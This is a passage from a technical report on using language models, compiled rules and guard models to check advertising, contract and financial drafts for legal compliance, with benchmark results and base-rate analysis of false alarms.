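Designers must also decide how much of each provision to include. Cymbler and colleagues at first allowed 6,000 characters per article, which cut the answer out of a few long ones. Including whole articles lowered accuracy because it gave the model a lot of irrelevant text. They settled on excerpts of up to 8,000 characters, selected according to the question.

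Splitting a document into passages for retrieval can easily separate a rule on wording from its conditions. An EU entry for a health claim, for example, has a permitted sentence and separate conditions of use. If the retrieved passage contains only the sentence, the model may approve a vitamin C claim for a yoghurt that has hardly any vitamin C.

### Claims that are missing from a list

When the law permits only the claims on a list, a claim may be prohibited because it is not listed, and there is no passage stating this for a search to find. For example, the EU's list does not include "super light". A search for that term will return the nearest entries, probably those for "light" and "reduced", and a model may treat them as evidence that the claim is permitted.

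The EU's main list of permitted health claims is in Regulation 432/2012, but the ban on unlisted claims is in Regulation 1924/2006. A search that returns only entries from the list gives the model examples of lawful claims but no reason to reject others.

Even with both documents, a system cannot establish that a claim is missing from the list by retrieving a few top-ranked passages. If the search returns the five closest entries, the entry that permits the claim could be sixth. The system needs the whole relevant list, or a lookup that covers all of it. Formal refusals by the European Commission help with claims that somebody has applied for, but a marketing team can easily invent a claim that has never been submitted.

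Models may be bad at noticing when something is missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that models reviewing clinical notes check what a note contains but overlook what it leaves out, a problem it calls "omission blindness". The paper's remedy is to check for each fact separately, grade how serious each one is, and flag the note if any critical fact is missing. The clinical validation was done by a physician who co-wrote the paper and had designed the grading tools, so an independent check would be useful.

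Something similar might work for advertising. The system would name the entry that permits each claim in the draft, and a claim with no entry would fail. Compiled rules, which put the list and its conditions into code, could do this reliably for exact wording. A model or a person would still have to judge paraphrases.

Treating a missing entry as a prohibition would be wrong under a banned list, where any wording not listed is allowed. A checker that treated "nutritionist" as forbidden in London because no register authorises it would block a lawful title. The system must therefore identify which kind of list it is searching before it interprets an empty result.

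### Standards spread over many rulings

When the rule is an open standard, the search may return plenty of relevant text without settling the question. Whether "secure" misleads an investor depends partly on how regulators and courts have treated similar words in similar advertisements. The closest match may be a ruling that involves the same word but was decided on the size of the small print, and a later ruling may have narrowed it.

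PrivaCI-Bench suggests how hard such a collection is to build. It includes 70 American privacy cases recorded by the American Civil Liberties Union, which involve laws as different as the Fourth Amendment and the Freedom of Information Act. Li and colleagues left the underlying law out of their collection because it was too complex and varied, so they have no retrieval results for these cases.

In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Legal Explanations for Regulatory Compliance in Social Media Influencer Marketing*, Gui, Bertaglia and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when models receive the text of an advertising standard. They used 1,143 English-language Instagram posts by influencers registered in the Netherlands: 592 disclosed advertisements, 127 hidden ones and 424 ordinary posts. They removed labels such as "#ad", then asked three models whether each post was advertising under the Dutch advertising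 codes and why.

One prompt gave only the names of the codes, another gave their full text, and a third added the official explanatory notes. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged posts that were advertisements with the share of advertisements that the model flagged. A perfect score is 1.

| Model | Names only | Full text | Full text and notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
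| GPT-5 nano | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The legal text made almost no difference to Gemini's score and slightly lowered the other two. GPT-5 nano became more cautious and found 86 per cent of the advertisements, down from 91 per cent. A much simpler model based on word counts scored 0.88. Gui and colleagues suggest that the models recognise advertising from promotional language they saw in training. On 95 ambiguous posts, where the rules ought to matter most, F1 scores were more than ten points lower, and again the legal text did not consistently help.

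The explanations did improve. Two assistants with legal training rated the explanations for 60 posts. When the models had only the names of the codes, 81 per cent of Gemini's explanations and 79 per cent of GPT-5 nano's contained no citation. When they had the text and notes, those shares fell to 3 and 1 per cent, and average helpfulness rose from about 3.3 to more than 4 out of 5. After correction for chance, the raters' agreement on the posts they both rated was modest. A senior legal scholar who read four of the explanations compared them to the work of a rather weak first-year law student.

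When the legal text is in the prompt, nearly every verdict comes with a citation, but the verdicts are no more accurate. The citations make them look better founded, which could easily mislead a reviewer.

### Deleting the rule to see whether the verdict changes

A counterfactual rule test checks whether a model's verdict depends on the rule in its prompt. The tester deletes, swaps or reverses the rule, keeps the case the same and sees whether the verdict changes. In *Verdict Without the Rule* (2026), Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues ran this test on five models in 20 domains, including the GDPR, the EU AI Act, money-laundering rules, academic integrity and the policies of companies such as GitHub and Reddit.

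Each prompt contained a rule and a scenario, and asked whether the scenario complied. Sadhu and colleagues then altered the rule in three ways. They deleted it, they replaced it with a rule from another domain, and they changed "must" and "shall" to "must not" and "shall not". The last change was possible only for rules that contain those words. For a model *M*, a document *d*, a rule *R* and an altered rule *R′*, the score for one case is

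*OCS = 1 if V(M, d, R) ≠ V(M, d, R′), and 0 otherwise*

where *V* is the verdict, compliant or non-compliant, and OCS stands for output compliance sensitivity. The average over many cases is the share of verdicts that changed. Sadhu and colleagues took up to 200 cases per domain from the OmniCompliance-100K dataset, which labels each case as complying or violating.

| Model | Rule deleted | Rule swapped | Rule reversed | All changes | Accuracy with rule | Accuracy without rule |
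|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.052 | 0.118 | 0.135 | 0.094 | 90.3% | 90.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.076 | 0.103 | 0.065 | 0.089 | 90.3% | 91.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.061 | 0.095 | 0.084 | 0.081 | 90.9% | 87.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.064 | 0.079 | 0.060 | 0.070 | 91.9% | 91.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 51.1% | 50.0% |

For every model, fewer than one verdict in ten changed. Sadhu and colleagues compare this with the rate they would expect if the verdicts before and after the change were unrelated. If a model answers "compliant" in a share *p* of cases before the change and *q* after it, that rate is *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*), which is roughly 0.5 for the four general-purpose models. The observed rates are far lower, but 0.5 is not a target, because an ideal checker's verdicts before and after the change would also be related.

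In the accuracy columns, three of the four general-purpose models did about as well without the rule as with it, and the fourth lost only 3.4 points without it. So in most cases the scenario was enough to get the answer right, and a model that read the rule carefully would often have given the same verdict as one that ignored it.

To study cases where the rule mattered, Sadhu and colleagues selected those that a model got right with the rule and wrong without it. Each general-purpose model had between 94 and 187 of these. In these cases, replacing the rule with an unrelated one changed 73 to 78 per cent of the general-purpose models' verdicts and all of the guard model's. This shows that models do sometimes depend on the supplied rule.

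However, the control is weaker than it looks, because it includes only cases in which removing the rule had already changed the verdict. Unsurprisingly, an irrelevant rule often changes the verdict in these cases too. Given each model's bias towards one answer, chance alone would have produced rates of 67 to 72 per cent. Only Llama 3.1 8B was clearly above its chance rate after correction for the number of tests.

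Reversing the rule changed only 33 to 52 per cent of the general-purpose models' verdicts in these selected cases. The samples were small (31 to 53 cases per model), and Sadhu and colleagues didn't establish what the right verdict would be under a reversed rule. The result is still worrying for rules on wording, because many of them depend on the difference between "may" and "may not".

Llama Guard is a guard model, a separate model that judges whether a request or a draft breaks a policy. Its developer trained it on 14 fixed categories of harmful content, which Sadhu and colleagues had to replace with each regulation. It then classified nearly everything as compliant. This is good evidence against using Llama Guard for a job it wasn't built for, but weak evidence about guard models designed to take new policies as input.

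The test also gave different results on other data. With Llama 3.3 70B, 25.5 per cent of verdicts changed on two sets of questions from LegalBench, where accuracy was no better than chance. On ContractNLI, 31.8 per cent changed and accuracy was 78.6 per cent. ContractNLI asks whether a contract supports a statement, which is much harder to guess without reading both. A company would therefore need to run the test on its own kind of text.

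Sadhu and colleagues tried two fixes on the cases where no alteration had changed the 70B model's verdict. In one, the model had to quote the most relevant clause before answering. No model improved significantly, and Qwen's accuracy fell by 2.8 points. The other was activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's internal signals while it generates an answer, here to push the answer towards or away from "compliant". On the two Llama models they tested this way, no setting did significantly better than no steering.

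These repairs had little room to raise accuracy, because the two Llama models were already right in about 92 per cent of the unchanged cases. Sadhu and colleagues also judged the repairs by whether accuracy rose, so they could have missed a repair that made the verdicts follow the rule more closely without raising accuracy.

Another important limitation is that the standard prompt included only the first 300 characters of each rule, so the decisive words may sometimes have been missing even before any were deleted. The prompt that asked for a quotation also gave the full text, so either change could explain a difference in results. All five models are older ones with downloadable weights, and current models may use supplied rules better. *Verdict Without the Rule* shows that a model can be highly accurate even when its answers don't depend on the rule, but its rates should not be taken as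 those of today's compliance products.

### Testing the search and the judgment together

A system can also be good at judging compliance but fail to find what it needs to judge. Zhang, Ran and Tang (2025) tested both abilities in *Can Large Language Models Detect Real-World Android Software Compliance Violations?* with CompliBench, a benchmark that uses the source code of Android apps and covers the privacy laws of Brazil, Singapore and Canada.

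In CompliBench's location task, each of six models received a file, a component or a single line of code and had to rank the articles of the law that the code might violate. In the judgment task, each model received a short, selected piece of code and had to name every article involved. Neither task required searching the law itself, so CompliBench tests whether models can link evidence to a rule and does not measure how well search engines find the rule.

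Zhang and colleagues combined a model's location score *x* and judgment score *y* for each law as

*S = 2xy / (x + y) × e^(−2|x − y|)*

The first part is an average that stays close to the lower of the two scores, and the second penalises a gap between them. They then combined the scores for the three laws, with another penalty for uneven results.

| Model | Location | Judgment | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
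| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.343 | 0.401 | 0.330 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.305 | 0.391 | 0.292 |
| GPT-4o | 0.294 | 0.396 | 0.274 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.092 | 0.369 | 0.085 |
| o1 | 0.072 | 0.352 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.059 | 0.388 | 0.054 |

Gemini judged selected code almost as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet but was far worse at linking whole files and components to the law, a difference that the judgment scores alone would not show.

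The formula always gives a low combined score to a model that is good at one step and poor at the other, and Zhang and colleagues never ran the two steps as a single system. Their written summary also gives GPT-4o the best combined score, 0.541, which contradicts their results table. The argument for testing a search and a judge together doesn't depend on these numbers, because an advertising checker that is excellent at assessing isolated claims is of little use if it misses the claim in the product's name.

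### Where looking the rule up works

Adding the rule corrected most errors in Epstein's benchmark, but deleting it changed few verdicts in Sadhu and colleagues' counterfactual test. Differences between the questions probably explain much of this apparent conflict. A story about a company that hides a data breach sounds like a violation even to somebody who has never read the GDPR, but nobody can work out the interval between two vaccine doses from a description of the patient. Most of Epstein's models were also newer.

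Retrieval should be most valuable for the arbitrary details of wording rules, which common sense cannot supply. A model hardly needs to look anything up to flag a claim that a yoghurt "cures cancer". It does need the rule for details such as the 30 per cent reduction that "reduced fat" requires in the EU, or the fact that Britain protects the title "art therapist" but not "arts therapist".

Retrieval can also make the choice of model matter less. In the French tax study, all eleven models scored between 95 and 99.5 per cent with the date-aware search. The lowest scorer, Gemma 3 27B, is a fairly small open-weight model that had answered none of the questions correctly from memory. Reading a number from the right article is simple, and questions that combine several provisions are harder. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, models did somewhat worse on those.

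The conditions for successful retrieval are easiest to meet when a company sells a few products in known places. A German pharmacy chain could have a lawyer collect the rules for its products, date them and mark which lists are exclusive. The collection might be small enough to include the whole relevant section in every prompt. The system would then not need to rank passages, and it would be possible to check that a claim is absent from a list. Somebody would still have to update the collection when the law changed.

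A general writing assistant has a much harder task because its users write for any country and about any product, and they seldom mention the law. Asking where the product will be sold could help more than a better search engine, which won't help much if the assistant is searching the wrong country's rules.

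## Checking a draft with word lists, compiled rules and guard models

Even a model with the right rule in its prompt can draft an unlawful sentence, so it makes sense to check the draft separately before publishing it. The simplest check is to search the draft for expressions on a word list. Compiled rules turn the law into yes-or-no questions, and a program combines the answers. A guard model takes the policy and the draft together and returns a verdict.

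### Word lists and blocked tokens

A word list takes almost no compute to run, gives the same result every time, and finds an exact match on page 40 of a brochure as easily as on page 1. But it matches only spelling, and whether wording is lawful also depends on the speaker, product, audience, place and date.

Matching by spelling causes many errors. A search for the British protected title "art therapist" finds it inside "part therapist, part coach" unless the program matches only whole words. A list containing only "dietitian" misses the other protected spelling, "dietician". Polish adjectives change with grammar, so a list with *gwarantowany* ("guaranteed") misses *gwarantowanego zysku* ("of guaranteed profit"). German joins words together, so a search for *Bio* as a separate word misses *Biojoghurt*. Software that reduces words to their dictionary forms fixes many of these cases, but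 each language needs its own version. An English list also doesn't work on a translated page, and translating the list takes both legal and linguistic knowledge.

A developer can also apply a list while the model is writing. Models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and some providers let developers block chosen tokens. This is an awkward way to apply legal rules because the same word often has a different token when it starts with a capital letter. A rare word may also consist of pieces that occur in harmless words, so blocking "diet" to prevent "dietitian" would make it hard to write about diets.

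A model that can't use a word may also replace it with a synonym. If it can't write "guaranteed returns", it may write "assured returns", which makes the same promise but isn't on the list. Blocking "guaranteed" would also prevent "returns are not guaranteed", which an honest fund brochure should include.

Implied claims are the most serious ones that word lists miss. In 2023 the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which enforces the UK advertising code, ruled against several airlines over environmental claims. Airlines generally shouldn't use language implying that their flights are sustainable or protect the climate, according to the ASA's *Clearing the air*. One of the airlines, Etihad, removed the phrase "Environmental advocacy" from its Google ads after the ASA contacted it. The ASA also doubted that Etihad's customers could travel with "total peace of mind" about the environment,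 according to the law firm RPC's *ASA rules against airlines for misleading green claims in paid-for ads*. A list of banned words would be unlikely to include "total peace of mind", because the phrase is ordinary in other contexts, such as travel insurance.

A list also blocks lawful text. An article that warns savers to avoid anyone offering a "guaranteed return" has to quote the phrase. A registered dietitian's website will use the title on every page, and a checker that blocks it prevents her from describing herself accurately. Adding exceptions for words such as "not" and "avoid" helps a little, but it can also let through "don't miss these guaranteed returns".

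A word list therefore works better for prompting questions than for deciding whether a draft breaks the rules. For example, the software could ask for a person's registration number when "dietitian" appears in their biography from a British clinic. This reduces over-blocking but doesn't help with claims that a word search misses.

### A health-claim rule as a logical tree

A compiled rule can depend on facts outside the draft's wording. It is a tree of simple propositions joined by "and", "or" and "not". A person or a model decides whether each proposition is true, and a program works out the result.

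Part of the EU's rule on health claims would look like this:

*breach = H and not (E and C)*

*H* is true if the draft states, suggests or implies a link between the food and health. *E* is true if the claim has the same meaning as an entry on the authorised list. *C* is true if the food meets that entry's conditions of use. A complete tree would need more branches, such as one for authorised claims in a misleading context.

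Suppose a yoghurt contains enough vitamin C to qualify for the authorised claim about the immune system, and the marketing team offers two drafts for the lid.

| Proposition | "Vitamin C helps your immune system work normally" | "Live cultures to keep your defences up" |
|---|---|---|
| *H*: implies a link with health | True | True |
| *E*: matches an authorised entry | True | False |
| *C*: meets the entry's conditions | True | False, as there is no entry |
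| Breach | No | Yes |

A word list that contained "immune" would have flagged the lawful draft and passed the unlawful one. The tree's result also depends on the recipe. If the manufacturer uses less fruit and the vitamin C falls below the threshold, *C* becomes false and the lawful draft becomes a breach, even with the same wording.

The program can't decide whether "helps your immune system work normally" means the same as the authorised wording. Somebody has to decide that, and a wrong answer leads to a wrong verdict. But a reviewer can see which answer produced the verdict and correct it, which is much harder when a model outputs only "non-compliant".

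### GUARDEN and the UK advertising code

Writing such trees by hand for a whole advertising code would take a long time. *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) describes GUARDEN, a system that builds them automatically. One model splits a rule into smaller rules and picks the "and", "or" or "not" that connects them. A second model scores the split, describes its faults and checks whether the rule is already too simple to divide. The first model redoes the split until the score stops improving, and the process repeats for each smaller rule. Every branch ends in an atomic proposition, which describes either the state of one object or a relation between two.

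GUARDEN checks an image by building a map of its contents with object detection, text recognition and depth estimation, then testing the propositions against that map.

For the advertising part of their benchmark, Kim and colleagues took 126 ASA rulings and used image generators to produce ten pictures of each violation. They made lawful counterparts by removing or correcting the offending detail. Of the 2,953 violation labels in this part, 1,188 (40 per cent) concern regulated product claims, such as claims about financial products, medicines, gambling and food. Food and nutrition claims account for only 86.

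The table compares GUARDEN with models that were simply given the rule in the prompt. Recall is the share of violations found, and F1, here out of 100, also accounts for false alarms.

| Method | Model | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule in prompt | Gemma 4 26B | 57.5 | 57.1 |
| GUARDEN | Gemma 4 26B | 69.8 | 74.9 |
| Rule in prompt | GPT-5.4 mini | 36.8 | 44.6 |
| GUARDEN | GPT-5.4 mini | 80.0 | 79.8 |
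| Rule in prompt | Gemini 3.0 Pro | 96.7 | 70.3 |

GUARDEN helped both small models a lot. But Gemini 3.0 Pro, a much stronger model, came within five points of GUARDEN's main result just by reading the rule, and it missed far fewer violations. A company that mainly wants to avoid publishing something unlawful might reasonably prefer Gemini and accept its extra false alarms.

It is also unclear how much of the gain would carry over to written drafts. When Kim and colleagues kept the compiled rules but let Gemma judge each proposition directly from the picture, F1 on advertising fell from 74.9 to 53.4, slightly below Gemma's score without the rules. So the compiled rules did not help by themselves, and GUARDEN also needed its visual tools. Propositions might be easier to judge in text, which needs no object detection, but Kim and colleagues didn't test that.

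Compiled rules have a clear advantage when the law changes because the edit can be small, although the evidence here is a single worked case. Until 2022, the test in the UK code was whether a gambling advertisement appealed more to children than to adults. The revised test is whether it appeals strongly to children, regardless of its appeal to adults, with an exception where the advertiser has taken steps to prevent this. GUARDEN's old tree used "or" to join tests of the characters, the text and the advertisement as a whole. The new tree replaces the test in each branch and adds "and not" for the exception. A casino advertisement with a cartoon mascot passed under the old tree and failed under the new one, in line with the rulings.

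Mistakes in compiling are the main danger. Kim and colleagues had three models audit the errors in the compiled advertising rules, and 86 per cent were vague terms such as "large" or "many". Most of the rest were missing conditions. The rule against hidden advertising had lost one condition and had an F1 of 1.3. Restoring the condition raised F1 to 100. One omission can make a rule almost useless without producing an error message, so every compiled rule needs to be tested on known violations.

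The vague terms are harder to repair. An advertising code uses words like "misleading" because nobody can list every misleading advertisement in advance, and a tree that ends in "the advertisement is misleading" still leaves the term undefined. Kim and colleagues gave the model similar past cases, which raised F1 on advertising from 74.9 to 77.3. Scores varied by a few points between runs, so the gain may be due to chance.

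Splitting a rule into neutral questions may also reduce over-blocking. On Meta's rules for social media content, Gemma wrongly reported a violation in 12.1 per cent of cases where the rule didn't apply, and GUARDEN did so in 2.0 per cent. The effect was largest for rules with alarming subjects. With the full rule on hateful conduct in the prompt, Gemma reported violations in 40.1 per cent of unrelated images, compared with 3.0 per cent for GUARDEN. A rule about disease claims might similarly cause a model to flag an innocent page about diabetes, though nobody seems to have measured this.

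### PolicyGuard and contract review

Better evidence on written documents comes from contracts. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026), a study from Fujitsu's Indian research company, checked non-disclosure agreements against one company's internal guidelines. A company might object, for example, to a contract that treats everything said aloud as confidential without requiring written confirmation.

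PolicyGuard first rewrites each guideline to describe the effect it is meant to prevent, so the rule doesn't depend on specific wording. It then converts the rule into a logical formula and writes a true-or-false question for each part. In the example above, one question would be whether the definition includes oral disclosures, and another would be whether it requires written confirmation. PolicyGuard tests each rule on a passage that deliberately breaks it, and a model repairs any rule that fails to detect the breach.

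During a review, a model finds the relevant clauses and answers the questions with supporting evidence. A logic solver called Z3 then uses those answers to determine whether the contract as a whole complies.

Malik and colleagues tested 95 guidelines on five real contracts, which gave 475 decisions, and the company's legal team verified the correct answers. Using GPT-4.1, PolicyGuard achieved an F1 of 73.7, compared with 42.9 for the best of four methods that simply prompted the same model. The prompting methods found many of the problems, but only 16 to 50 per cent of their flags were right, depending on the contract and the prompt. Their accuracy was 73 to 76 per cent, lower than the 86.5 per cent that calling everything compliant would have achieved.

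PolicyGuard was also more consistent than direct prompting. Over ten runs, 97 per cent of its decisions never changed. Direct prompting was right in 76.1 per cent of cases on a single run, but it was right on all ten runs in only 69.1 per cent of cases, even with the setting meant to minimise randomness.

Adding the rewritten guideline to an ordinary prompt, without compiling it into logic, raised accuracy from 76.1 to 84.4 per cent, almost half of the way to PolicyGuard's 93.4. Rewriting vague guidelines clearly is therefore worth doing even if nobody compiles them.

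PolicyGuard's advantage may shrink with better models, as GUARDEN's did. On 40 of the guidelines and four of the contracts, Claude Opus 4.6, working as an office agent from the raw policy text, scored an F1 of 65.4. PolicyGuard scored 70.8 with the older and smaller Sonnet 4.5, a lead of 5.4 points compared with 30 in the main comparison.

PolicyGuard checks for missing safeguards only within the clauses it has retrieved, not across the whole contract, so it could presumably report a safeguard as absent when it appears elsewhere. Supplement labels raise the same problem, because the claim may be on the front and the FDA disclaimer on the back. The test covers only one company's guidelines and one type of contract, and Malik and colleagues could not release the guidelines or the contracts for others to check.

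### FinGuard, a guard model for Chinese financial rules

A guard model labels a draft "safe" or "unsafe" without using the logical tree, and often gives the category of violation. This approach suits open standards, which are hard to compile, and it takes little work to set up. But nobody can inspect the reasoning step by step, and the verdict may not depend on the supplied rule at all, as the counterfactual tests on retrieval showed.

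Most guard models learn general categories of harm, such as violence and hate speech. In *FinGuard*, Dou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained one on financial regulation instead. They collected 3,120 public documents from Chinese financial regulators and used a large model, Qwen3.5 397B, to extract the specific prohibitions from each one. Software grouped similar prohibitions, and three financial experts corrected the groups. The resulting taxonomy has 11 categories and 35 subcategories, including money laundering, lending fraud and violations of consumer rights.

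To create the training data, the same large model expanded a short list of keywords for each subcategory into 4,722. It then wrote questions about how to commit a violation and disguised many of them, such as by presenting them as requests from a compliance officer. It also wrote a lawful counterpart to every question. For example, it paired "How to fabricate financial statements" with "How to identify fabricated financial statements". These pairs train the guard to distinguish unlawful requests from lawful ones that use the same keyword, which a word list can't do. A range of models answered the questions, including some whose safety training had been removed, and other models labelled the answers by majority vote.

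Dou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 8B, a small model, on these examples, then had it both write new questions and classify them. They rewarded question-writing most when the classifier got the question right about half the time, so the questions stayed difficult as the classifier improved.

Experts checked the labels on the test set's 1,020 question-answer pairs. The table gives F1 scores out of 100. The last row, calculated from the make-up of the test set, is the score a program would get by flagging everything.

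| Checker | Questions | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| FinGuard (8B) | 90.2 | 85.4 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 78.7 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.3 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict setting | 35.5 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3 8B, before training | 16.7 | 22.9 |
| Flagging everything | 84.4 | 47.2 |

The scores for questions are less impressive than they look, because 73 per cent of the questions were unsafe and flagging every question would have beaten every model except FinGuard. The scores for answers are more informative, because only 31 per cent of the answers were unsafe. FinGuard has a large lead on answers, but it had an advantage because the test questions came from the same process as its training data. The general models were not trained on such data, although one of them, Qwen3.5 397B, had generated the questions.

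FinGuard's results give little information about promised returns. Its taxonomy has no category for them. The nearest is "Misleading Marketing", which covers false promotion and hidden risks, but Dou and colleagues report no separate score for it. For questions, they report an F1 of 88.8 for the wider category of consumer rights violations, which also includes abusive debt collection and forced bundling.

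Helping someone break a rule is also different from breaking one. The experts' guidelines classed an answer as unsafe if it gave methods or encouragement for breaking financial rules. A brochure that reads "earn a guaranteed 8% a year" gives no advice on breaking a rule, but may break one itself. A guard model trained mainly on requests for illicit help might not flag the brochure.

Dou and colleagues also tested FinGuard on policies it hadn't seen. They took ten policy documents from new sources and extracted the prohibitions. FinGuard was then trained on questions it generated from these prohibitions, without any human-labelled examples. On 100 new questions written by experts, its F1 score rose from 68.4 to 93.6.

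All 100 questions were unsafe, so these scores mean that FinGuard caught 52 before the extra training and 88 after it. Because the test contained no lawful questions, FinGuard may have become better at recognising violations or just more likely to flag any question about consumer rights. The improvement also required further training, so it doesn't show that a company can get the same performance by pasting a new policy into the prompt. Whether a guard trained on one country's law can handle another's also remains open.

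Dou and colleagues acknowledge that FinGuard covers only one country and one language, and that its documents reflect the rules at the time of collection. A Chinese bank would need to retrain it as the rules changed, and a British bank would have to start again from its own regulator's documents.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a company checks 1,000 drafts, of which 5 per cent are unlawful. Its checker catches 90 per cent of the unlawful drafts and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the lawful ones.

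The checker flags 45 of the 50 unlawful drafts and 95 of the 950 lawful ones, so only 32 per cent of its 140 flags are correct. It passes the other 860 drafts, including five unlawful ones.

In general, if *b* is the share of drafts that are unlawful, *s* the share of those that the checker catches, and *f* the share of lawful drafts that it wrongly flags, then

*share of flags that are right = bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)*

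The table shows what happens per 1,000 drafts when the checker still catches 90 per cent but the other two numbers change.

| Unlawful drafts | False-alarm rate | True flags | False flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 5% | 10% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 5% | 2% | 45 | 19 | 70% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 4.5 | 99.5 | 4% |

When violations are rare, lowering the false-alarm rate increases the share of flags that are correct far more than catching the last few violations does. In the original example, raising the catch rate from 90 to 100 per cent would add only five correct flags to the 140.

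This also makes benchmark scores hard to apply. Nearly three-quarters of the questions in FinGuard's test were unsafe, so even a poor checker's flags would mostly have been right. At a company where few drafts break the law, most of the same checker's flags would be false alarms.

How to handle false alarms depends on what happens after a flag. If a lawyer spends two minutes on each, 140 flags take less than five hours, which probably costs less than one unlawful campaign. If the software automatically deletes or rewrites the flagged wording, it spoils 95 lawful drafts to fix 45 unlawful ones. A lawyer who finds that two flags in three are wrong may also start approving flagged drafts without reading them closely.

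A company could run a second checker on the flagged drafts. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, about 50 flags would remain and about 80 per cent of them would be right. But the second checker would also miss four or five of the unlawful drafts the first had caught. In practice, the gain would be smaller, because two models are likely to misjudge the same ambiguous sentences.

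### Automated monitoring by the UK regulator

The ASA's Active Ad Monitoring system collects advertisements that are already public from social media, search engines and websites. Machine-learning models, increasingly including language models, then pick out those likely to break a rule. Each week the ASA's experts receive an organised list with an explanation of each possible problem, according to an ASA briefing note. The experts decide whether to act.

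The ASA's monitoring system scanned 28 million advertisements in 2024. In 2025 it scanned more than 60 million, across over 30 projects on subjects such as gambling, prescription weight-loss medicines and environmental claims, according to the ASA's *Active Ad Monitoring system* page. The Media Leader's *ASA's AI monitoring system processed twice as many ads last year* reports that the system led to 68 formal rulings in 2025, nearly a quarter of all those the ASA published that year. It also credits the system with the 22,383 advertisements that companies changed or withdrew in 2025, but the ASA's *Annual Report 2025* attributes that number to the ASA's work as a whole.

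After the airline rulings, the ASA monitored about 140,000 advertisements for similar claims and found five that clearly broke the rules, or one in 28,000. A filter that wrongly flagged 10 per cent of lawful advertisements would have sent the experts about 14,000 to read, with at most five clear violations among them. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would have produced about 140 wrong flags.

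The briefing note doesn't give the system's error rates, so it is hard to say how many violations it missed. The five also include only clear cases, and borderline ones may have been more common. Still, the figure suggests that violations can become so rare after a well-publicised ruling that almost every automatic flag will be wrong, so the ASA has good reason to leave the decisions to people.

### Starting from approved claims

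A company can also reduce the number of unlawful drafts that reach a checker. Claim Advisor, a tool from the consumer goods company P&G, lets staff search a log of claims that the company's lawyers have already approved, with links to the supporting technical documents. Staff can reuse an approved claim directly for a similar product or another sales channel, according to *Accelerate Creation of Product Claims Using Generative AI* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

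Claim Advisor also writes new claims and ranks them by simulating consumers' preferences. The new claims don't come from the log, so they still need technical tests and legal review. In a comparison using rounds of 30 claims, 20 per cent of those written by people were highly appealing to consumers, compared with 33 per cent of Claim Advisor's in its first round and 100 per cent in its second.

Liang and colleagues measured the claims' appeal to consumers, but not whether the claims were lawful or how many passed legal review. Appeal and lawfulness could easily conflict, since consumers may well prefer "stops colds" to "contributes to the normal function of the immune system". A tool that keeps revising its claims to suit consumers' choices could therefore produce a larger share of unlawful drafts, which would give the legal department more work.

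Reusing an approved claim is safer, but the approval was for a particular product, place and date. A claim that lawyers cleared for an American shampoo in 2023 may be unlawful on the same bottle in France today. Claim Advisor lets users filter searches by age group and product line. Filters for country and approval date would be at least as useful for legal purposes.

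## Putting rules into instructions and training

A company can also give the model its rules before the model drafts anything. The company can write them into the system prompt, or the developer can train the model on them. Rules in the prompt are easy to change, but the model has to follow all of them at once. Training the model on the rules means they no longer have to be in the prompt, but it makes them much harder to change.

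### Standing lists in the system prompt

A system prompt for a British clinic might ban the title "dietitian" for anyone not on the register and the phrase "guaranteed results", and require a sentence about consulting a doctor. Such lists tend to grow because each complaint or new ruling adds a line.

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduces IFScale, a test of how well models follow instructions as the list gets longer. Each of 20 models wrote a business report that had to contain between 10 and 500 given words, and a program counted how many appeared. With 500 words, the best model included 68 per cent of them. Most errors were omissions, and with 150 to 200 words the models were noticeably more likely to miss words near the end of the list.

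Those scores are now out of date. The software company Arize reran the test around May 2026, and its *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reports that newer models included all 500 words. GPT-5.5 still included about 99 per cent of the words as the number rose to 5,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half of 5,000 words, and DeepSeek V4 Pro left out nearly half of 2,000.

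But including a given word is about the simplest instruction there is, and IFScale gives credit for each word separately. A label with one unlawful claim is unlawful however many other rules it follows. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, therefore counted only answers that broke no rule. Five models each wrote short essays under 10 to 160 rules. Five of the rules were always present and covered features such as length, the number of paragraphs and the exact closing sentence. The rest required or banned particular words. The table gives the share of answers that followed every rule.

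| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

Much of the gap between these results and Arize's arises because the chance of breaking at least one rule grows with the number of rules. If a model follows each rule with probability *p*, and its failures are unrelated, it follows all *k* rules with probability *p*^*k*. A model that follows each rule 99 per cent of the time would follow all 20 rules in 82 per cent of answers, all 80 in 45 per cent, and all 500 in fewer than 1 per cent.

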